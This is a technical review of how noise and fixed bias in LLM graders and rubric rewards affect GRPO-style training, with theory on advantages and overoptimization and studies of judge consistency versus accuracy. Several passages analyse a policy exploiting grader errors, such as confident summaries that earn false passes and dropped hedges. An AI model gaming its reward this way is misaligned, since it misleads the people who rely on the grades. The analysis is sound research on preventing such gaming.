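$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,(T(y)-\bar T)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make $y$ more likely. $T(y)$ is the average reward $y$ would get over infinitely many gradings, which test theory calls the "true score", and $\bar T$ is its mean over the policy's answers. The random part of each grading drops out because it averages zero for every answer. It still makes individual updates less accurate, but this effect shrinks with the square root of the number of independently graded answers. A systematic error is part of $T(y)$, so more sampling doesn't remove it.

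With the noisy grader, sound answers earn 1 on average and unsound ones 0.5. The average update therefore always favors sound answers, and training can continue until every answer is sound. The biased grader gives full marks to every answer except unsound ones without a summary, so training removes only those. If the other three kinds of answer keep equal shares, 67% of the policy's answers end up sound. Every answer then passes, so training has no further effect. The grader's rate of false passes has risen from 50% to 100%, while its repeat consistency has been perfect throughout.

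The result can be worse if the policy starts out weak. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyzes an idealized version of GRPO in which several kinds of answer earn the same reward. The kind that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If only 10% of the answers are sound at first and 45% are unsound but have a confident summary, training with the biased grader would produce a policy that writes unsound answers with confident summaries.

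Rad and colleagues also calculate how much random errors slow training. They use Youden's index, $J$, which is 1 minus the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. After normalization, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share $p$ of bad answers then changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

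where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the example, the noisy grader has a $J$ of 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.43, so the gap in advantage is 1.15. A perfect grader would have a gap of 2, so training with the noisy grader starts at 58% of full speed.

In this model, the share of bad answers falls to zero as long as $J$ stays above zero, and noise affects only how long that takes. If $J = 0$, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. False failures cause the most delay late in training, when they make the share of bad answers shrink in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time.

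The model averages over all possible samples and assumes random errors and unlimited training time, whereas real training has a limited budget. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

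A grader's consistency when regrading the same answer is a poor guide to which of its errors a policy can exploit. If a grader wrongly fails one particular answer every time, the error is stable in the terms of test theory. But a policy rarely writes the same long answer twice, so it learns little from that error unless many other answers share the feature that caused it.

A bias can also do less harm when it is less consistent. If the biased grader passed unsound answers with summaries only half the time, those answers would earn 0.5 on average, and sound answers would again earn more. Egashira and colleagues saw this effect in training when they made one harmful rule apply only half the time. Making a biased grader more consistent could therefore make it worse for training.

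### Groups with no differences and groups with only noise

If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A grader that passes every answer is therefore perfectly consistent but gives the policy no learning signal. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, addresses the same problem in evaluation. It keeps a criterion only if three judges agree on it for all ten reports written for a query, then removes criteria that give all ten reports the same verdict.

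Noise causes the opposite problem, because the normalization turns even a single random error into a large advantage. If all four answers in a group should pass but the grader fails one by chance, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. In a group of 16, the one failed answer gets −3.87.

Such groups are common even with a fairly careful grader. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of sound answers, a chance failure appears in about 19% of all-sound groups of four and 56% of those of 16. These failures favor no particular answer, so they cancel out in the long run. But as the policy improves, they make up a growing share of what it learns from. If only 1% of its answers are unsound, and the grader fails all of those plus 5% of the sound ones, five out of six failing verdicts are mistakes. This is the best theoretical argument for consistency, and it applies mostly to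 policies that are already good.

Gupta and Joshi describe two variants of GRPO that treat these groups differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the chance failure in the group of four would get −0.75 and the others +0.25. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, but it would still keep a group whose only difference came from a chance failure. With one grading per answer, such a group cannot be distinguished from a useful one because, as *RAR^2* (2026) shows, the spread of verdicts mixes real differences with noise.

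### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the zero-advantage problem to rewards that differ only slightly. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the reward across the current policy's answers to one prompt. This variance doesn't measure how much one answer's score changes between gradings, because the paper's theory gives each answer a fixed reward.

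Their first theorem sets a minimum on the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average reward for a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\!\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, and $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to true quality. Language models assign probabilities with a softmax function, which makes the training objective nearly flat when all the likely answers earn similar rewards. The proof shows that the slope also cannot steepen quickly, so the policy makes little progress for some time.

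People usually judge a reward by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward trains it arbitrarily slowly, while another trains it fast despite ranking almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate reward scores one good answer far above all the others. The third theorem shows that a reward that works well for one starting policy can be almost useless for another.

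These proofs assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients. The second and third also assume that each possible answer has its own parameter, so learning about one answer has no direct effect on similar ones. None of these assumptions holds for real language models, so the ideas were tested in training.

They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from the policy. They made a sixth reward by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which kept the ranking of answers the same but separated them less well. The table shows the two extremes of the five, along with ArmoRM's original and compressed scores.

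| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (the "true" reward) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward even did better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the exact values mean little. Accuracy matters more as training continues,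 because the learned rewards stop improving true quality sooner and may start to reduce it.

All of these rewards give an answer the same score every time, so differences in repeat consistency cannot explain the results.

The experiment is harder to apply to rubrics when training uses GRPO, because it used RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would undo much of the compression if the scores contained no noise, but it would also enlarge any noise. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up a low-variance reward amplifies noise in the estimated gradient, and in their preliminary tests the scaling did not change the results. Rescaling also cannot help when all the verdicts in a group are the same.

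*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examines which reward errors do harm. Wrong scores for answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect. If a poor answer's score is already below average, it usually doesn't matter how low it is. Scoring mediocre answers too low can even help if the policy writes them much more often than excellent ones, because it can keep the policy from getting stuck on them. The theory again uses a simplified policy and exact gradients, and it covers one prompt at a time.

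This result matters for rubrics because they give partial credit. In the bicarbonate example, answer B earned 0.73 without explaining its advice. If the policy writes many answers like B and few like C, a grader that consistently awards B-like answers 0.73 could keep the policy writing them for a long time. Shang and colleagues found that credit for partly correct answers could slow training in this way when the grading was rule-based.

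### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy is trained on an imperfect reward for too long. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's preferences, and then optimized policies against the proxies.

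They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy, and reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

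$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, with $\alpha$ describing the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that overtakes it. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the decline in gold reward. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic curve fits about equally well.

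Gao and colleagues considered whether noise could explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction has the same form as the reliability coefficient. If $X$ and $Z$ vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. With this kind of noise, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The measured gold reward did fall, so the noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly blame relationships that hold for ordinary answers but break down for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a policy optimized for length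 will pass that point. Their proxies were fixed models that give the same answer the same score every time, so overoptimization happened even with perfect repeat consistency.

In this calculation, $Z$ could be either a chance error in one grading or a fixed error attached to the answer. Best-of-$n$ usually grades each answer once, so an answer can win through a chance error just as easily as through a fixed one. Reinforcement learning grades many similar answers over time, and only a fixed error keeps raising the scores of the same kind of answer.

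Later theory shows that the bell-curve assumption matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study training with a KL penalty when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. A policy can then raise its average reward without limit by very rarely writing an answer whose reward is far too high, while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true quality does not improve. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

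Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The rubric formula with both signs always gives a score between 0 and 1, so no answer can have an enormous error. A bounded reward can still favor the wrong answers, as the biased grader did. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think real reward errors probably aren't.

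### Errors among the best answers

Training concentrates on high-scoring answers, so errors there should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a reward whose error is a fixed function $f$ of true quality. They measure quality by rank, so that it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and assume that $f$ only reshuffles the ranks. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, the trained policy's quality is a weighted average over the proxy scores $u$:

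$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

$q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is their weight. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty lets the policy move further. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high scores most of the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight.

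Applying the formula to three graders shows how much this matters. All three give perfectly repeatable scores. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order of the worst fifth, and one reverses the order of the best fifth. Both faulty graders have a correlation of 0.98 with quality.

| Grader | Average quality at KL 0.65 | At KL 1.3 | At KL 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ranks correct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
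| Worst fifth reversed | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best fifth reversed | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Grading errors among the best answers cause overoptimization, in which quality rises and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point, while errors among the worst answers do almost no harm. The model does not include errors that depend on anything besides quality, such as a bonus for length.

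Zhang and colleagues then checked where real rubrics fail. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini used them to grade pairs of answers. The researchers compared these grades with GPT-4.1's own overall preferences. The grades favored the preferred answer in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Each result was a majority vote over five gradings, so sampling noise probably explains little of the gap. Ties counted as errors, and they note that rubrics can easily give excellent and merely great answers the same score. Strong answers are probably also harder for any judge to rank.

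To improve the rubrics, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguish them. For one medical prompt, the new criterion was whether the answer says urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs raised accuracy on strong answers to 47.9%. On health prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, with the same grader throughout. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which may have inflated the gain in win rate, but the policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

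### Predictions for training experiments

Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet extended the mathematics of random errors to exploitable errors in group-based training. Experiments can still test the existing theory's predictions.

1. Moderate random error should mainly slow training. Averaging repeated verdicts should therefore save time more than it improves the final policy, except when the budget is short or the policy is already good.
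2. A fixed bias should do more damage than random error at the same initial rate, if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it. False passes should be worse than false failures, because the policy can seek out the first and learn to avoid the second. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports both patterns for policies that supply their own rewards.
3. When the policy exploits a bias, the grader's rate of false passes should rise during training. Under purely random error it should stay about the same.
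4. Selecting criteria for consistency alone should help little, and it should do harm if most of the remaining criteria give every answer the same verdict.
5. Improving a grader's accuracy on the policy's best answers should help more than an equal improvement on its worst.

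## Studies of judges on fixed answers

The simplest way to test whether consistent judges are also accurate is to have many judges grade the same answers several times and compare their verdicts with known labels. This can show whether a developer who picks the most consistent judge is likely to get an accurate one. Measuring how well a judge works as a source of rewards would require training a policy, which these studies don't do.

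*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine developers. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question, following the same general comparison instructions throughout. The questions came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of open-ended answers, labeled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 harder items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

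All judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. For 17 of the judges, the researchers repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times and showed the answers in both orders. They also turned off or limited built-in reasoning in several models, which might have done better with full reasoning.

### Raw agreement and kappa

On MT-Bench, judges that agreed with the experts about 85% of the time had a kappa near 0.48. Across all 21 judges, the gap between percent agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance.

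Chance agreement explains only part of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), so chance agreement is about a third, and correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out every item that the experts called a tie. With chance agreement of a third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge and experts agreed on only about 65% of all items. On RewardBench, which has no ties, correcting for chance explains nearly all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 94.3% of the labels, which should give a kappa of 0.89, and its actual kappa was 0.88.

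The missing ties matter for training as well as for statistics. When experts see no difference between two answers but a judge scores one higher, GRPO trains the model on that difference in scores.

Agreement also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so JudgeBench is better for testing whether consistency and accuracy are linked.

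### Repeatable judges that are often wrong

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable judge in the study. Its test–retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992 by Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like statistic that can handle several runs at once. It also had the worst position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

The researchers measured position bias by showing every pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time, excluding ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High reliability doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

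The table gives JudgeBench results for eight of the 17 judges, ordered by test–retest reliability.

| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Kappa with correct labels | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.941 | 0.633 | 14.6% |
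| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.325 | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 0.283 | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 15.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 0.596 | 22.7% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally repeatable, but Qwen was barely better than guessing, while Gemini was nearly always right. GLM-5 was the least repeatable of all 17 judges but had twice the kappa of Qwen 3 8B.

Norman and colleagues do not report how closely the two rankings match, but we can calculate it from their published figures. Across the 17 judges, test–retest reliability and kappa on JudgeBench have a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without Qwen 3 8B, the correlation rises to 0.62. With so few judges, 0.37 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. On MT-Bench the rank correlation is 0.02, though the kappas are so close together that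 chance affects their order.

One reason for the weak link is that these judges seldom contradicted themselves, so they must have repeated most of their mistakes from run to run. Llama 3.3 70B had an alpha of 0.89 and picked the wrong answer about a third of the time. If it picked each answer about half the time, that alpha means that two runs disagreed on about 5% of items. Even a majority vote over unlimited runs could then lower its error rate by at most about 5 percentage points.

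### Where consistent judges are also more accurate

How often a judge keeps its verdict when the answers swap places predicts its accuracy much better. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation between this rate and kappa is 0.89 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on MT-Bench.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found the same pattern on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2. Judges that changed fewer verdicts tended to be more accurate (the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957). Yang and colleagues describe this as an association on one benchmark, and they tested only two model families. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

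Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is arithmetic. When only one answer is correct, a judge that changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. Qwen 3 8B changed 36.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, so at least 18% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong. Repeating an identical prompt can also reveal errors, but it reveals very few at temperature 0. Changing something that should not affect the verdict reveals many more, which supports Zhu's advice to reword the grading instruction instead of just running it again.

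There is also some evidence that repeat consistency helps identify accurate judges. The two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the three with the highest test–retest reliability, along with Qwen 3 8B.

### Steady scores that people disagree with

Detailed scoring instructions do not remove the problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) gave two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and writing constraints, and described what each range of scores meant. Each model scored 300 answers three times, giving a single score from 0 to 100 each time. Nine people scored the same answers.

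| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B gave more repeatable scores but agreed less with people. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, since their confidence intervals overlap widely. The difference in average distance is clearer, but it comes partly from LLaMA-3-8B's leniency, and GRPO would cancel any leniency that applied equally to every answer.

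More importantly, both correlations are low. With scores this repeatable, the ceiling from test theory is close to 1, so random grading error can explain very little of the shortfall. Human disagreement cannot explain much either, because the average correlation between the nine annotators' scores was 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text.

The better judge also depended on the task. On mathematics, the correlation with human judgments was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.03 for LLaMA-3-8B. On instruction following, it was 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.46 for LLaMA-3-8B. Each correlation was based on only 60 answers. All 300 answers came from GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and many were very short, so the results may not carry over to the long answers of a modern policy.

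Choi and colleagues found an even wider gap between reliability and agreement with humans when models judged images. Seven models rated generated and edited pictures with reliability coefficients between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than for most text tasks, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The researchers suspect that the models judged aspects of the pictures other than those people cared about.

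On text, Choi and colleagues found that larger models were generally less affected by typing errors and synonyms in the grading prompt, but the range of their quality estimates was no closer to the human range. More detailed grading instructions made judges steadier but did little to raise the reliability coefficient. The researchers interpret this as a gain in stability with no real improvement in the ability to tell answers apart. This matters for rubrics because writing more explicit criteria is one of the usual ways to make graders consistent.

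### Edits that should change a verdict

A judge should keep its verdict when an edit makes no difference to quality and change it when the edit does make a difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both. Their invariance score $S$ is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Their sensitivity score $R$ is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes:

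$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \ \text{for harmless edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \ \text{for meaningful edits}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$, and $Tx$ is the text after the edit. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific statement claims more than its evidence supports. A language model wrote harmless edits, which changed formatting, tone or the order of clauses, and meaningful edits, which made a well-supported statement claim too much. For example, a meaningful edit might extend a result about one river basin to all basins, or turn "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Three people independently decided whether each edit changed how much the statement claimed. The researchers kept 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

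Across seven judges, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. $S$ was high partly because the judges graded on a scale and the researchers chose a cut-off for each one that kept $S$ at 0.90 or above. A less cautious cut-off would have raised $R$ but caused more false alarms.

The judges missed some kinds of edits more often than others. Their sensitivity averaged 0.383 for edits that broadened a claim and 0.262 for edits that made it more forceful. It was lowest, at 0.210, for edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

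The same study compared each judge's sensitivity with its consistency, measured as how often it gave the same statement the same grade twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade 41% of the time and was the most sensitive judge, with an $R$ of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time and had an $R$ of 0.093. A consistent judge can still be sensitive, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always repeated its grade and had an $R$ of 0.408.

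Coarse grades probably explain part of this. A judge that uses only a few grades can repeat them easily but is less able to register small differences. Claude Haiku 4.5's grades allowed nine usable cut-offs, while those from GLM-4.7 Flash, which repeated its grade 98% of the time and had an $R$ of 0.168, allowed two. Developers who simplify a scoring scale to make a grader more consistent may lose the small distinctions that separate a policy's answers.

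Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors of the benchmark labels on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On MT-Bench, the best predictor picked the answer that people preferred in 67.4% of pairs. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge could therefore agree with people partly because it responds to style, which is a reason to be careful with these labels.

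### One rule or fifty-seven

Rubric graders can check each criterion in a separate call or check the whole list at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this choice changes the verdicts. They simplified OpenAI's published rules for its models into a list of 57 and had six judges decide whether the AI's replies in 500 conversations broke them.

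In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI urges someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as possibly encouraging illegal behavior when it checked only the relevant rule, but not when it checked the full list.

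Depending on the judge, grading shifted by a statistically significant amount for between 65% and 79% of the rules. Almost all the shifts were towards more lenient grading in the longer list. Many of the largest were for rules about style, such as "Be warm", but grading also shifted for rules about preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope of action.

Liao and colleagues compare a judge's verdict on a whole list of rules with its verdicts on each rule checked separately. A conversation breaks the list if it breaks any one rule, so they count the judge as inconsistent on a conversation if it finds a violation with one method but not the other. The share of conversations on which judges were inconsistent rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

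Random noise would produce some of that rise. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, at random, two independent rounds of checking would disagree about the list as a whole in 8% of conversations with two rules and 43% of those with 57. But such noise would not push verdicts in one direction, so it cannot explain the leniency.

The problem cannot be detected from a judge's answers within a single call. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, their rule verdicts almost always matched the overall one. Going through the rules this way reduced the inconsistency with separate checks for three judges but increased it for two.

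Training Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the full list match its separate checks worked better, reducing inconsistency from 71% to 38%. But the researchers had no correct labels for the 57 rules, and they say training the separate checks to match the full list would have been equally valid. Either method would have produced a more consistent judge without showing which verdicts were right. Liao and colleagues cite some evidence for separate checks, which gave better results on rubrics in work by Pan and others.

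A rubric reward gets worse when a judge stops enforcing a criterion, because that criterion then has no effect on training even though it is still in the rubric.

### Changing the run, the wording or the judge

Verdicts vary most when two answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. About half the pairs were nearly stable, with 3% of verdicts in the minority, while the rest averaged 24%.

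The answer order varied randomly between runs, so these figures mix sampling noise with position bias. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the minority share to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although this setting can also lower a grader's agreement with experts. The verdicts on one pair still split evenly at temperature 0, as they would if the judge always picked the answer in the same position.

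Hard pairs needed more repeated votes than easy ones to reach a stable majority. On average, the majority of 11 votes had a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 votes were too few to reach that probability.

The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average score was above 9, and about 45% of the variance in scores was noise. Test theory predicts that noise makes up more of the variance when the graded answers are alike. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was under 0.4 points, yet in direct comparisons the judges often picked a clear winner. A policy's answers to one prompt may be just as closely matched.

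Running a judge more times does not remove its dependence on the prompt's wording. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Replacing one judge with the other changed the majority verdict on 7 of the 29 pairs (kappa = 0.51). The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording or judge was more accurate.

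Developers often respond to such variation by taking the majority of several votes, but this works only if the votes' errors are independent. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time. A majority of five votes would be right 68% of the time if the errors were independent, but still only 60% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.95.

Yang and colleagues sampled repeated votes from the same judge at temperature 0.7 and measured the correlation between the votes' errors. In this setting, a high error correlation means high repeat consistency. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. When the correlation is high, extra votes add almost nothing because the judge nearly always makes the same mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

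Yang and colleagues also formed juries from several model families, but these did worse than they would have if the members' errors had been independent. Tiwari's results also suggest that models share errors. Scores from LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either set did with human scores. Agreement between judges can therefore overstate how often they are right.

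Using a larger or newer judge does not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues compared each Qwen3 model with the next size up, and each MiniMax release with the next one, on three sets of answer pairs. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear gain after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

### What changes when a policy writes the answers

None of these studies trained a policy on the judges they tested, so their measurements may not carry over directly to training. For example, a rubric grader usually sees one answer at a time, so answer order can't bias it. Even when a reward comes from comparing two answers, developers can randomize the order and the policy can't control where its answer appears, so position bias acts much like random error. Qwen 3 8B's position bias is good evidence that repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy,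 but it may harm training less than the size of the bias suggests.

The missed hedges that Chen and colleagues found could do more harm, because a policy can easily learn to leave out "may". If a grader gives the more forceful version the same marks, the reward does not discourage the omission, and it encourages it if another criterion favors confident or concise writing. Whether a policy learns to omit hedges depends on the rest of the rubric and on how far training goes, and a study of fixed answers cannot show the effect of either.

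The answers also change during training, so a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark may not last. Similarly, e-rater's agreement with people fell on essays written to fool it.

Most of these comparisons are also between different models, which differ in much more than consistency. Liao and colleagues made a single judge more consistent but left the effect on model training to future work.

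## Training experiments that add noise or a fixed bias to the reward

Researchers can test how a grading error affects training by deliberately adding one kind of error to a correct checker, training a policy on the resulting rewards, and then evaluating the policy with the original checker. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, where a program can supply correct verdicts. One group has also deliberately added biases to a rubric grader.

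### Randomly reversed verdicts

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards on a random share of the problems, so that every correct answer to those problems scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. Without reversals, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems reversed, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training collapsed.

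A grader that reversed 40% of its verdicts at random would agree with itself in only 52% of regradings (0.6² + 0.4²), so a reward with almost no repeat consistency can still train a much better policy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why. Reversing every verdict in a GRPO group turns each advantage into its exact negative. If that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

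$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 0.4$, the average update still points in the right direction but is a fifth of its normal size. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, but similar cancellation should occur with PPO.

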